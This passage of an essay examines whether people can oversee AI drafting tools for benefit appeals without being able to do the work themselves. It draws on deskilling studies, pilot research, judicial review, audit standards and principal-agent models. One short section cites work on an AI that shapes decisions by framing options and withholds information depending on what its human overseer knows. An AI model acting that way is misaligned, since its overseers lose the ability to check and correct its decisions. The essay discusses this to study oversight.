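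It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone would not have changed such experienced doctors much in a few months. But if so, it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma that quickly. The researchers suggest instead that people who rely on a machine become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Vigilance lost in this way might return after a few weeks without the tool, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI. They worry that doctors come to look for the machine's marks instead of for growths.

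Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, accept the drop but interpret it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view this does harm only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, degraded or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule periods of work with the tool turned off. This would fit the view that an institution can maintain expertise on behalf of its members, although they want the doctors who use the tool to get this practice, not only a panel.

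Nobody has shown that the Polish doctors improved at those other parts of the task. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-researchers describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses, and they ask for rigorous trials.

Other colonoscopy research has found no loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even in examinations without AI, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined. Some of the study team had helped develop the tool, and none of the doctors were beginners. The editorial also says that the drop in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced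 endoscopists, but that study included no inexperienced endoscopists. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of cancer detection, mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

Three years is a much better test of deskilling than three months, so these results make the Polish figure look less like a general rule. But endoscopists are a favourable case in one respect, because they still do the examination when they use a detection tool. They steer the camera, look at the same screen and decide what to remove. The appeals officer who signs drafts has stopped doing the equivalent of all three, so the colonoscopy studies may underestimate how much skill she would lose.

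### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots stopped doing much of their work by hand decades before doctors began using detection tools. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use in routine and unusual situations, graded their flying, and periodically asked them what they were thinking about.

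The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, they found it harder to track the aircraft's position, decide on the next navigational step, and recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

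The evidence about hand-flying is mixed. Budzyń and his co-researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann for the view that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skill. The study by Casner and colleagues is also small and more than a decade old. Still, it matters to the dispute because the abilities that had faded are the ones a supervisor depends on. A pilot monitoring an autopilot rarely needs manual skill, but she does need to know where she is and notice a faulty instrument.

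The link between pilots' wandering minds and weaker skills can support either side. It suggests that supervisors can maintain the necessary thinking skills if they follow the flight closely enough. An officer might likewise stay competent by predicting each draft's result before reading it, but she would then be doing part of the work herself. The pilots also had thousands of hours of flying experience, so their results don't show what happens to people who start out as supervisors. And the link is only a correlation, and pilots with weaker skills may also have been less interested in the flight.

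### Never acquiring the skill

The best available experiment on newcomers comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly wrote Python code but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to finish as fast as possible. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write complete solutions to both.

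Afterwards all the participants took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The assistant users had not finished the coding work significantly faster. The unaided group scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, including among people who had programmed for several years.

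The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, say what a piece of code does, and explain concepts. It left out writing code, since an assistant can easily fix the syntax. The gap between people who worked alone and people who used the assistant was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because those who worked alone ran into more errors and had to fix them. This analysis was not part of the plan they registered in advance, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people who learned with the assistant fell furthest behind in the skill that supervision needs most. Anthropic's engineers had the same worry about their own skills.

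Not everyone who used the assistant learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they had used it:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
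| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who scored lowest kept asking the assistant to find and fix their mistakes, and they were also the slowest. An officer who responds to every doubt about a draft by asking the machine to check it again does much the same. The people who scored highest let the machine write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. On the face of it, this supports the view that humans need only supervise. It suggests that a newcomer could learn from the machine's drafts if she asked why each one came out as it did.

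There were only two such people, and nobody had assigned them to work that way. Those who asked good questions may have been stronger or more curious programmers who would have scored well anyway. To find out whether the habit preserves learning, researchers would have to randomly assign it. An officer would also have a harder time learning this way, because she can test fewer of the machine's explanations than a programmer who can run the code.

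The trial also covers only about an hour of learning, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the people who used AI would have caught up over the following weeks, or whether the others would have forgotten what they had learned. All the participants could already program, so they are more like an officer learning a new benefit than one who has never decided an appeal. The assistant only answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with newer tools, which do the work without waiting for questions.

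In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform and checking recordings of participants' screens. If an agency told its officers to decide 20 appeals a month by hand, it could expect some of them to consult the machine first, especially when there was a backlog, and the practice would then preserve much less skill than planned.

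### Supervisors who have never done the work

None of these studies is a months-long comparison of trained supervisors who cannot do a task with practising experts who can. The mammography study compares radiologists with other radiologists. Qazi and colleagues studied only qualified doctors, and the colonoscopy research began with people who had long been able to work unaided. The two pooled analyses come closest, because they include online workers alongside professionals, but their results differ on whether it matters who takes part, and online workers have rarely had much training in supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues add that their results do not establish how working with AI affects whether people keep their skills.

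A benefits agency could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning experienced officers either to keep deciding 20 appeals a month by hand or to only supervise the machine, and by training a group of newcomers in supervision alone. After a year, everyone would take the test with 20 hidden wrong drafts that an agency could use to certify supervisors. If the supervisors did as well as the officers who kept deciding appeals, the case for keeping everyone in practice would be much weaker. If the experienced officers who only supervised did much worse than those who kept deciding appeals, that would be evidence of deskilling. If only the newcomers did badly, the agency might need to have its officers learn to decide appeals by hand, but not to keep them in practice throughout their careers.

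The experiment would need about 108 officers, 36 in each of three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. This assumes that officers' scores typically vary by about 15 percentage points around their group's average, partly because officers differ in ability and partly because 20 drafts is a short test. An agency with eight officers could not run the experiment alone. The agency running it would also have to keep the machine unchanged for the year, or at least record every update, because otherwise it could not tell whether the officers had become worse at catching errors or the errors had become harder to catch.

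## How courts, auditors and managers oversee work they cannot do

Nobody has run the year-long experiment comparing trained supervisors with practising experts, but for decades judges, auditors and hospital managers have signed off work they could not have done themselves. Their record is only rough evidence, because they all rely on other safeguards. Opponents search the work for mistakes, specialists can lose their licences, and managers can see whether patients recover or die. An appeals agency that copied the arrangement without such safeguards might get much worse results.

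### Judges and the lead in petrol

In November 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The law allowed this if exhaust fumes "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers of lead additives, including Ethyl and DuPont, challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A panel of three judges struck it down because they thought the agency had misjudged the science. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full court overruled the panel and upheld the order.

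The judges were not toxicologists, but they went through the studies one by one in their opinion. The manufacturers pointed to a neighbourhood where women living 457 metres from a highway had slightly more lead in their blood than women living 33.5 metres away. The judges answered that the researcher had found the difference insignificant. He had also found that lead in the air fell by more than 60% within the first 30 metres, so two groups living beyond that distance would not be expected to differ much. In another neighbourhood, women living 3.7 metres from the road had 32% more lead in their blood than those living at least 38 metres away. A careful reader can follow this argument without any training, but the judges did not have to find the weak point themselves, because the manufacturers had pointed it out.

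Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges should stay out of such arguments. He called the review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, and warned that judges with opposing views would each produce plausible but simplistic accounts of how much weight a study deserved. He wanted courts to insist instead on a procedure that exposes the agency's reasons to scrutiny by other scientists and the public. He also complained that the EPA had left the judges to work out when it had received each piece of evidence. He did not rule out that a court might find a scientific decision irrational, but he thought judges should be more reluctant to do so the less they understood.

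Judge Harold Leventhal replied that the law expects judges to learn whatever technical background they need, as they do in patent cases. In his view, they need to understand enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning is irrational, but they do not have to decide the technical question themselves. If the reasoning is not irrational, they must uphold the decision even if they would have decided differently. Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how agencies used them. Leventhal thought it "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", because a judge who approved a decision without understanding it would be rubber-stamping it.

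If the appeals officer followed Bazelon, she would ask whether the man had seen the assessor's report and had a chance to answer it, whether the draft dealt with every document, and whether an outsider could follow its reasons. If she followed Leventhal, she would also learn enough about falls and walking tests to tell whether the draft's treatment of the doctor's letter made sense, though not whether it gave the letter exactly the right weight. This knowledge is close to the interactional expertise that Collins acquired among physicists. Neither judge thought a reviewer should be able to set the limit on lead herself.

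The case offers some support to both views. The panel and the full court read much the same studies and reached opposite conclusions, as Bazelon feared. But one of the best points on the losing side required no toxicology, only checking dates and counting responses. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented, showed that several of the EPA's health studies had arrived only weeks before it issued the order. He also found that in the last 60 days, 20 people and organisations sent the agency 24 submissions, only one of which was a substantial critique of the new health evidence. At least 218 had commented on an earlier occasion. The majority thought that the public had had enough opportunity to comment.

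### What became of Bazelon's remedy

Two years later, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Bazelon's approach. Bazelon had written an opinion setting aside a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the environmental effects of reprocessing nuclear fuel and storing the waste. The commission had received comments from more than 40 individuals and organisations and held a two-day hearing, but it had not let its opponents cross-examine witnesses or demand documents. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, generally sets the maximum procedure that judges may demand. Agencies can add more, but courts can force them to do so only in extremely rare circumstances.

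Rehnquist argued that if judges could decide afterwards which procedure would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time. He also denied that more procedure automatically produces better evidence. He sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the evidence supported the rule, which is closer to the review Leventhal wanted. *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a comment published in the Environmental Law Reporter soon after the ruling, objected that as environmental questions become more technical, judges are less able to review the substance and so have more need of procedures that force a thorough debate.

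The ruling concerned who may impose procedures on an agency, so it offers little evidence about whether procedural supervision works. A benefits agency can impose any steps it likes on its own machine. But Rehnquist's warning about agencies protecting themselves still applies. If officers reject every draft that does not discuss all the documents, the supplier will adjust the machine until it discusses each one at length. Officers will then have more to read in their ten minutes, and the reasons may be no better.

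Part of the procedural approach survived. According to an account published by the D.C. Bar, courts had already begun to require agencies to disclose the data behind a rule and to respond to all significant comments, and Leventhal was the main author of those requirements. The nuclear rule returned to the Supreme Court in 1983 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*. The Court upheld it and told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what ambiguous laws mean, but it kept deference to agencies' findings of fact.

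Also in 2024, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to an objection that commenters had raised. The first version of the opinion confused nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The justices could still have been right about the missing answer, because a person can often see that a question has gone unanswered without being able to answer it, as the officer does when a draft ignores the doctor's letter.

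Judges who review agencies can rely on well-funded opponents to look for errors. In the lead case, DuPont had paid for its own study, and the manufacturers' lawyers searched the agency's evidence for flaws. A man who has lost his disability benefit may have no lawyer, and if the machine wrongly grants an appeal, the claimant has no reason to complain. A drafting machine has no built-in opponent, so the agency would have to create one, perhaps by paying for claimants' advisers or by having a second system argue the other side. Higher courts could also review the judges' decisions. The man can appeal again too, but only if he can tell from the decision that something went wrong.

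### Judges as gatekeepers of expert evidence

Trial judges face a similar problem when a lawyer calls a scientist as a witness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony away from juries. It gave them some questions to ask, which the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, lists in its account of the ruling. The Court called the inquiry flexible and told judges to look at the expert's methods, not the conclusions. A judge can ask all of the questions without being able to do the science, and an appeals officer could ask much the same about her machine:

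| What the judge asks about the expert's method | What the officer could ask about the machine |
|---|---|
| Can someone test it, and has anyone done so? | Has anyone compared its drafts with decisions that a panel reached without seeing them? |
| Has it been through peer review? | Have people outside the supplier examined how it works? |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | How often is it wrong about appeals like this one? |
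| Do standards control how people use it? | Who can change its instructions, and does anyone retest it afterwards? |
| Do people in the field generally accept it? | Do experienced appeals panels rely on it? |

Under the opinion, judges also consider whether a theory is falsifiable, meaning whether some observation could show it to be wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he did not know what this meant and suspected that some federal judges would not either. He did not want them to become "amateur scientists".

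*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. They overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, whether or not their state had adopted the *Daubert* test. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% a clear understanding of error rates. The survey began by telephone, and concepts are hard to explain well that way, so some of the others may have understood more than they could say. Even so, many judges were willing to ask questions whose answers they would have had trouble interpreting.

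For the appeals officer, the question about error rates may be the most useful. Suppose that 40 of her 1,000 appeals a month depend on a relative's diary, and that these include 12 of the 30 wrong drafts. The machine's error rate is 3% overall, but it is 30% on the appeals with diaries and under 2% on the others. If she sent all 40 to the panel, it would spend 80 hours and correct 12 decisions. That is as many corrections per hour as in the earlier example, where she picked out 50 doubtful drafts herself, but here she does not need to recognise a weak draft. She only has to know that an average can hide a high error rate on one kind of appeal, though somebody with first-order expertise must have measured the rate for each kind.

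### Whether judges notice a flawed study

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges could evaluate research themselves. Each judge read a description of an expert's psychological study, which was either sound or flawed and either had or had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. Overall, 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the soundness of the study nor peer review affected their decisions, so the judges did not recognise the flaws or rely on peer reviewers to have caught them.

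Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more favourably than untrained judges did. They were also less impressed by a study with a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Most of them had presumably never run a psychology experiment, so this is some evidence that people can learn to judge research they do not do, which supports Leventhal more than Bazelon. But the judges were not assigned to training at random, and those who sought it out may have been better at this kind of reasoning anyway.

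Lawyers may not catch the flaws a judge misses. When Kovera and McAuliff later gave lawyers a similar task, whether the study had a control group did not affect their decisions about trying to exclude it. Jurors may at least notice when something is missing. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, found that 248 people eligible for jury service rated a study lower if it lacked a control group, but not if it had a confound or a biased experimenter.

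*Daubert* changed what judges do. Janet Raloff reports in *Science News* that challenges to expert evidence in federal civil cases rose from about 20 a year in the early 1980s to nearly 150 a year by the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30%. Judges also excluded more of the evidence. However, judges can become stricter without becoming more accurate, just as an officer who overrides more drafts may spoil more than she corrects. In published opinions from the same period, judges still tended to rely more on the older test of whether a field generally accepts a method than on the new criteria. The older test is probably the easiest for an outsider to apply, because she can ask people in the field instead of assessing the method herself.

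Nobody appears to have directly repeated either of these studies of judges. The closest newer evidence is a survey summary by CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics. Most of the judges surveyed had received training in forensic evidence since joining the bench. They considered DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence, and bite marks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners did. This is encouraging for supervision, because some people who did the work estimated its error rates less accurately than the judges did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, but the survey could not show whether they excluded the right evidence.

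In this task judges again have opposing parties, each of which can hire its own expert. Judges can also question an expert under oath about how he reached his conclusion. The agency cannot put a machine under oath, but unlike a court, it can measure the machine's error rate instead of asking for an estimate.

### Auditors and their specialists

An auditor who signs off a company's accounts may depend on an actuary's estimate of what the company owes its pensioners, or an engineer's estimate of how much oil is in the ground. Audit standards set out what the auditor must do when using such estimates in far more detail than *Daubert* does for judges.

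In the United States, *AS 1210*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), covers outside specialists hired by the audit firm. The auditor must find out about the specialist's licence or certification, experience in that type of work and reputation in the field, and must not use the work of someone with too little skill. The auditor must also check whether the specialist has ties to the company. The two then agree who will test the data, the assumptions and the methods. Afterwards, the auditor checks whether the conclusions in the specialist's report fit the other evidence and the auditor's own knowledge of the company. If they don't, the auditor must do more work or ask the specialist to do it.

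Often the company being audited has hired the specialist to help produce the figures that the auditor must check. The PCAOB staff guide *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) accepts that an auditor typically lacks the specialist's expertise and may not see all of the work. It asks the auditor to test whether the company's data are accurate and complete, and to evaluate whether the main assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate, but not to redo the work.

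Suppose the company owes a pensioner £10,000 in 20 years. If the actuary assumes that money set aside today will earn 5% a year, the company needs £3,769 now. If she assumes 4%, it needs £4,564, or 21% more. The auditor may be unable to build the actuary's model, but he can compare her assumption with current interest rates on bonds and check whether her list of employees matches the payroll. He can therefore check parts of the estimate against independent sources, although no such source exists for the total.

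How closely an auditor checks a specialist's work depends on the specialist's skill and on who can influence her. The PCAOB guide compares an oil company's engineer, who estimates its reserves, with an experienced actuary from a respected firm that has many clients. The engineer earns a large part of his pay from bonuses tied to the company's earnings and reports to its chief financial officer, while the actuary has no other connection to the company. The auditor should look much harder at the engineer's data, assumptions and methods. A benefits agency could apply this to its machine's supplier, which would have the same kind of interest as the engineer if its fee depended on how many drafts the officers signed unchanged.

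The international standard, ISA 620, takes a similar approach. In the XRB's New Zealand version, the auditor has "sole responsibility" for the audit opinion, and using an expert does not reduce it. Recent amendments align the standard with new ethics rules on relying on outside experts (The Accountant, *IAASB makes targeted revisions*). The amended text from the IAASB (2026), the international board that writes the standard, still defines an expert as an individual or organisation, and AS 1210 refers to a person or firm. On that wording, a drafting machine cannot be the expert or specialist, though the company that supplies it might be.

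An appeals officer could check a draft's data, method and assumptions separately in the same way. She can check the data by comparing the draft's list of documents with the file, and part of the method by seeing whether the draft applies the legal tests in the right order. The assumptions are harder to check because there is no outside figure, like the interest rate on a bond, to compare with the weight given to a doctor's letter. Under the audit standard, however, she would only have to judge whether an assumption is reasonable, and with some training in how panels have treated such letters, she might be able to tell when one is not.

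The comparison is seriously limited because auditors use these rules only for fields other than their own. AS 1210 excludes income tax and information technology, which it treats as specialised areas of accounting and auditing, so the ordinary rules for supervising an audit team apply to people who contribute that work. An auditor may rely on an engineer for the size of an oil field, but he doesn't ask the engineer whether the accounts are fair. The appeals officer already relies on an outside expert when she reads the doctor's letter. But the machine also drafts the legal decision, which is in her own field and is the part of the job that an auditor keeps. The rules for specialists are therefore a better guide to how an officer who can decide appeals might use medical evidence than to whether someone who cannot decide appeals could sign the decisions.

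Liability also supports the auditor's checks. Investors can sue an audit firm, and PCAOB inspectors reopen its work. The actuary has a licence and a reputation to protect. A benefits agency could put some of the same pressure on the machine's supplier, for example by deducting money for every wrong draft that a panel finds in a random sample. It could also have inspectors reopen a share of each officer's signed decisions. Both measures would need people who can decide appeals.

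### Managers who could do their staff's work

Doctors run some hospitals and professional managers run others, so the two can be compared. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, took the 100 US hospitals that ranked highest in a well-known media guide for each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart disease and surgery. She traced the careers of their 300 chief executives and found a strong association between having a doctor in charge and a higher quality score. The American Association for Physician Leadership, which has an interest in the subject, puts the difference at about 25% and adds that this difference does not prove that doctors make better leaders.

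Researchers cannot use a trial to settle whether doctors manage hospitals better because, as Goodall points out in *Should physicians manage hospitals*, nobody can assign chief executives to hospitals at random. Excellent hospitals may attract ambitious doctors as chief executives, or prefer to appoint them. The economist Hanna Glenn also warns that this selection complicates direct comparisons of executive teams. Goodall's hospitals were all near the top of their field, so her result may not hold for ordinary ones. The ranking also drew partly on a survey of doctors, who might favour hospitals run by doctors.

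Evidence from Germany is more mixed. Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020) compared 370 hospitals, controlling for size, ownership, competition and the chief executive's tenure. Hospitals run by doctors had fewer pneumonia deaths and more satisfied patients. Those run by people with economics or business degrees had better results in hip and knee surgery, and there was weaker evidence that their finances were better. The surgical results are the opposite of what we would expect if overseeing work required being able to do it.

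A doctor who runs a hospital cannot do most of its work. A former cardiologist knows little more about replacing a hip than a well-read manager does. She brings some general sense of what good medicine looks like and the ability to talk to other doctors. This is closer to interactional expertise than to first-order expertise, the ability to do the work itself.

In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), Benjamin Artz, Amanda Goodall and Andrew Oswald used surveys of American and British employees to study how supervisors' competence relates to job satisfaction. One measure of competence was whether workers thought their boss could do their job if necessary. A supervisor's technical competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they examined. Satisfaction also rose when workers stayed in the same job and their supervisor's competence increased. This makes it less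 likely that cheerful people simply rate their bosses generously, but a worker whose mood improves for some other reason may still start to think better of the boss.

These results apply only partly to supervising a machine. A competent boss may improve the work because skilled people want to join her team and respect her criticism, but these benefits don't apply to a drafting machine, which has no morale. Her ability to recognise good work and her knowledge of what to ask for could still help. Staff happiness is not evidence of either, so the studies of hospitals are more relevant here than the surveys of employees.

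Hospital managers learn how their patients fared. A manager with a business degree may not know how to treat pneumonia, but she can see that too many patients on one ward are dying of it and bring in someone who does. Her doctors may also complain to her, or to a regulator if she ignores them. The head of an appeals agency has no comparable measure of results, and if a machine has replaced most of the officers who could decide appeals, few people are left to tell her that its drafts have got worse.

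## What makes a decider's authority real

Agency officers who have lost the skill to decide appeals still have the right to decide them. Economists were asking how much such a right matters long before machines drafted decisions, because company boards also approve proposals that they understand less well than the people who wrote them.

### A boss who depends on what she is told

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates the options and recommends one. At first, neither knows which of several projects are good. One project would earn the principal the most profit, but the agent may prefer another, perhaps because it would help his career.

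Each can spend effort finding out. The principal succeeds with probability E, and she then chooses her own favourite whatever the agent recommends. The agent succeeds with probability e. If only he succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice could be much worse. His favourite earns her a fraction α of B on average. In the simplest version, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. If neither learns anything, they do nothing and she earns nothing. Before the cost of her effort, the principal therefore expects

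E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

Let B = 1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8. A principal who never learns the facts (E = 0) expects a payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the agent's choice prevails in 90% of cases. If she learns them half the time (E = 0.5), her formal authority is the same, but she expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86, and the agent's choice prevails in only 45% of cases.

The formula also shows why she might not bother to raise E. An increase of one percentage point brings her (1 − αe)B of a point, or 0.28 here. If the agent knew the facts 99% of the time and shared her preference 97% of the time, it would bring her only 0.04. A principal with an excellent agent can lose nearly all her real authority by choosing sensibly how to spend her time, as the managers in Gan and Gan's model do when they cut practice.

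Aghion and Tirole find that principals approve more proposals without examining them when they have many subordinates or must decide quickly. They mention company directors and thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished and then usually have to approve it. An officer who handles 1,000 appeals a month and first sees each case as a finished draft is in much the same position.

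In a human organisation, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to find things out, so leaving him alone has an advantage. If the principal's checking cut the agent's chance of learning the facts, e, from 0.9 to 0.6, a principal who learned them herself half the time would expect a payoff of only 0.74, hardly more than if she knew nothing. A drafting machine doesn't try less hard because an officer checks its work, so the officer has one less reason to leave it alone.

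Later work applies the model to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. In the man's appeal, a draft that covers only whether the assessor measured the 200 metres correctly leaves out what his falls mean. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) considers a machine that pursues its own aims. How much it discloses could then depend on its estimate of what the human knows, just as Aghion and Tirole's agent may withhold information from a boss who would use it to overrule him. A tool that drafts appeals probably has no aims of its own, though its supplier may prefer that officers not look too closely.

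### Where the model fails

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who has learned the facts always picks the project that is best for her. They acknowledge in a footnote that the relative competence of principal and agent might also affect who has authority, but leave it out of the model.

Suppose instead that the officer from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time against the machine's 97%, imposes her own answer in a share E of appeals. The share of correct decisions is 0.8E + 0.97(1 − E), which is 97% if she never steps in and 88.5% if she decides half the appeals herself. As in the original model, she gains control as E rises, but now fewer decisions are correct.

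In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent also admits when he has learned nothing, because an uninformed recommendation could hurt him too. The machine drafts a decision whether or not it has learned anything, so the officer has to judge which drafts rest on knowledge.

### When overriding the machine helps

In practice the officer reads drafts and reverses the ones she thinks are wrong. If each appeal has a yes or no answer, a reversal fixes a wrong draft but adds an error when the draft was correct. The table shows what two invented reviewers would do with 1,000 drafts. The ordinary reviewer catches half of the errors and reverses 3% of the correct drafts. The expert catches 80% of the errors and reverses 1% of the correct drafts.

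| Reviewer | Machine alone | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 15 | 29 | 95.6% |
| Expert | 97% | 24 | 10 | 98.4% |
| Expert | 99.5% | 4 | 10 | 98.9% |

The agency would have had 14 more correct decisions if the ordinary reviewer had signed everything unread, even though she sounds careful. The expert, with the same skill in both cases, improves on the results of the 97% accurate machine but worsens those of the 99.5% accurate one.

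If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong drafts and reverses a share *f* of the right ones, and the machine's accuracy is *a*, she corrects more drafts than she spoils when

d / f > a / (1 − a).

A reviewer improves a machine's accuracy when the share of errors they catch, divided by the share of sound drafts they reverse, is greater than the number of sound drafts the machine produces for each wrong one. That number is about 32 for a 97% accurate machine and 199 for a 99.5% accurate one. The ordinary reviewer's ratio is about 17 and the expert's is 80, so the ordinary reviewer improves any machine less than about 94% accurate, and the expert improves any less than about 98.8% accurate. In 1,000 drafts, the 99.5% machine makes five errors. An expert who catches four of them improves the result only if they reverse fewer than four of the 995 sound drafts.

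American bail judges receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and often override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

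On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance.

All of these judges could decide a bail case without the algorithm, but that ability was not enough to make most of their overrides worthwhile. The best judges had about as many years of experience as the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another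 defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Bail is easier to study than appeals because the law gives bail judges a single aim, preventing misconduct, and the outcome is visible for everyone they release. Laboratory results are similar, including those of most experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who judged whether statements were lies with help from a 90%-accurate model were right 76% of the time. If they had always followed the model, they would have been right about 89% of the time.

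### When to pass the case on

The ordinary reviewer can still be useful if she sends the drafts she doubts to another person or panel instead of reversing them. She flags about 44 drafts, and the machine is right on about 29 of them (66%). Escalating these drafts improves the month's accuracy if the person or panel gets more than about two-thirds of them right. If they get 90% right, the month's accuracy rises to 98.1%.

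Even a colleague who is right 80% of the time, much less often than the machine, would raise accuracy to 97.6%, because she sees only the drafts where the machine is weakest. But flagged appeals are probably harder than average, so someone who gets 80% of all appeals right may get fewer than two-thirds of these right.

The panel has to be more accurate as the machine improves. If the machine were 99.5% accurate, the ordinary reviewer would flag about 32 drafts, 30 of which would be correct. The panel would have to decide more than 92% of the flagged drafts correctly to avoid doing net harm.

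*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a stricter arrangement, in which a person and a machine decide every case separately and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability p and the machine with probability a, and all their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy is

p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p.

The final decision is right when the person and the machine are both right, or when only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. If officers are right 80% of the time and the machine 97%, the final decision is right 95% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. The officers would have to be right more than about 85% of the time to improve on it. Both people also need the expertise to decide cases themselves, and somebody has to spend two hours on every file, so the method would suit a small number of serious decisions better than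 1,000 appeals a month.

The machine can sometimes select which cases to pass to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues found that their AI checked facts more accurately than people did, even when several people decided by majority vote. But on the claims where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those claims and leaving the rest to the AI was more accurate than using the AI alone. An agency could do the same if its machine's low confidence was a good predictor of errors, which the agency would have to test.

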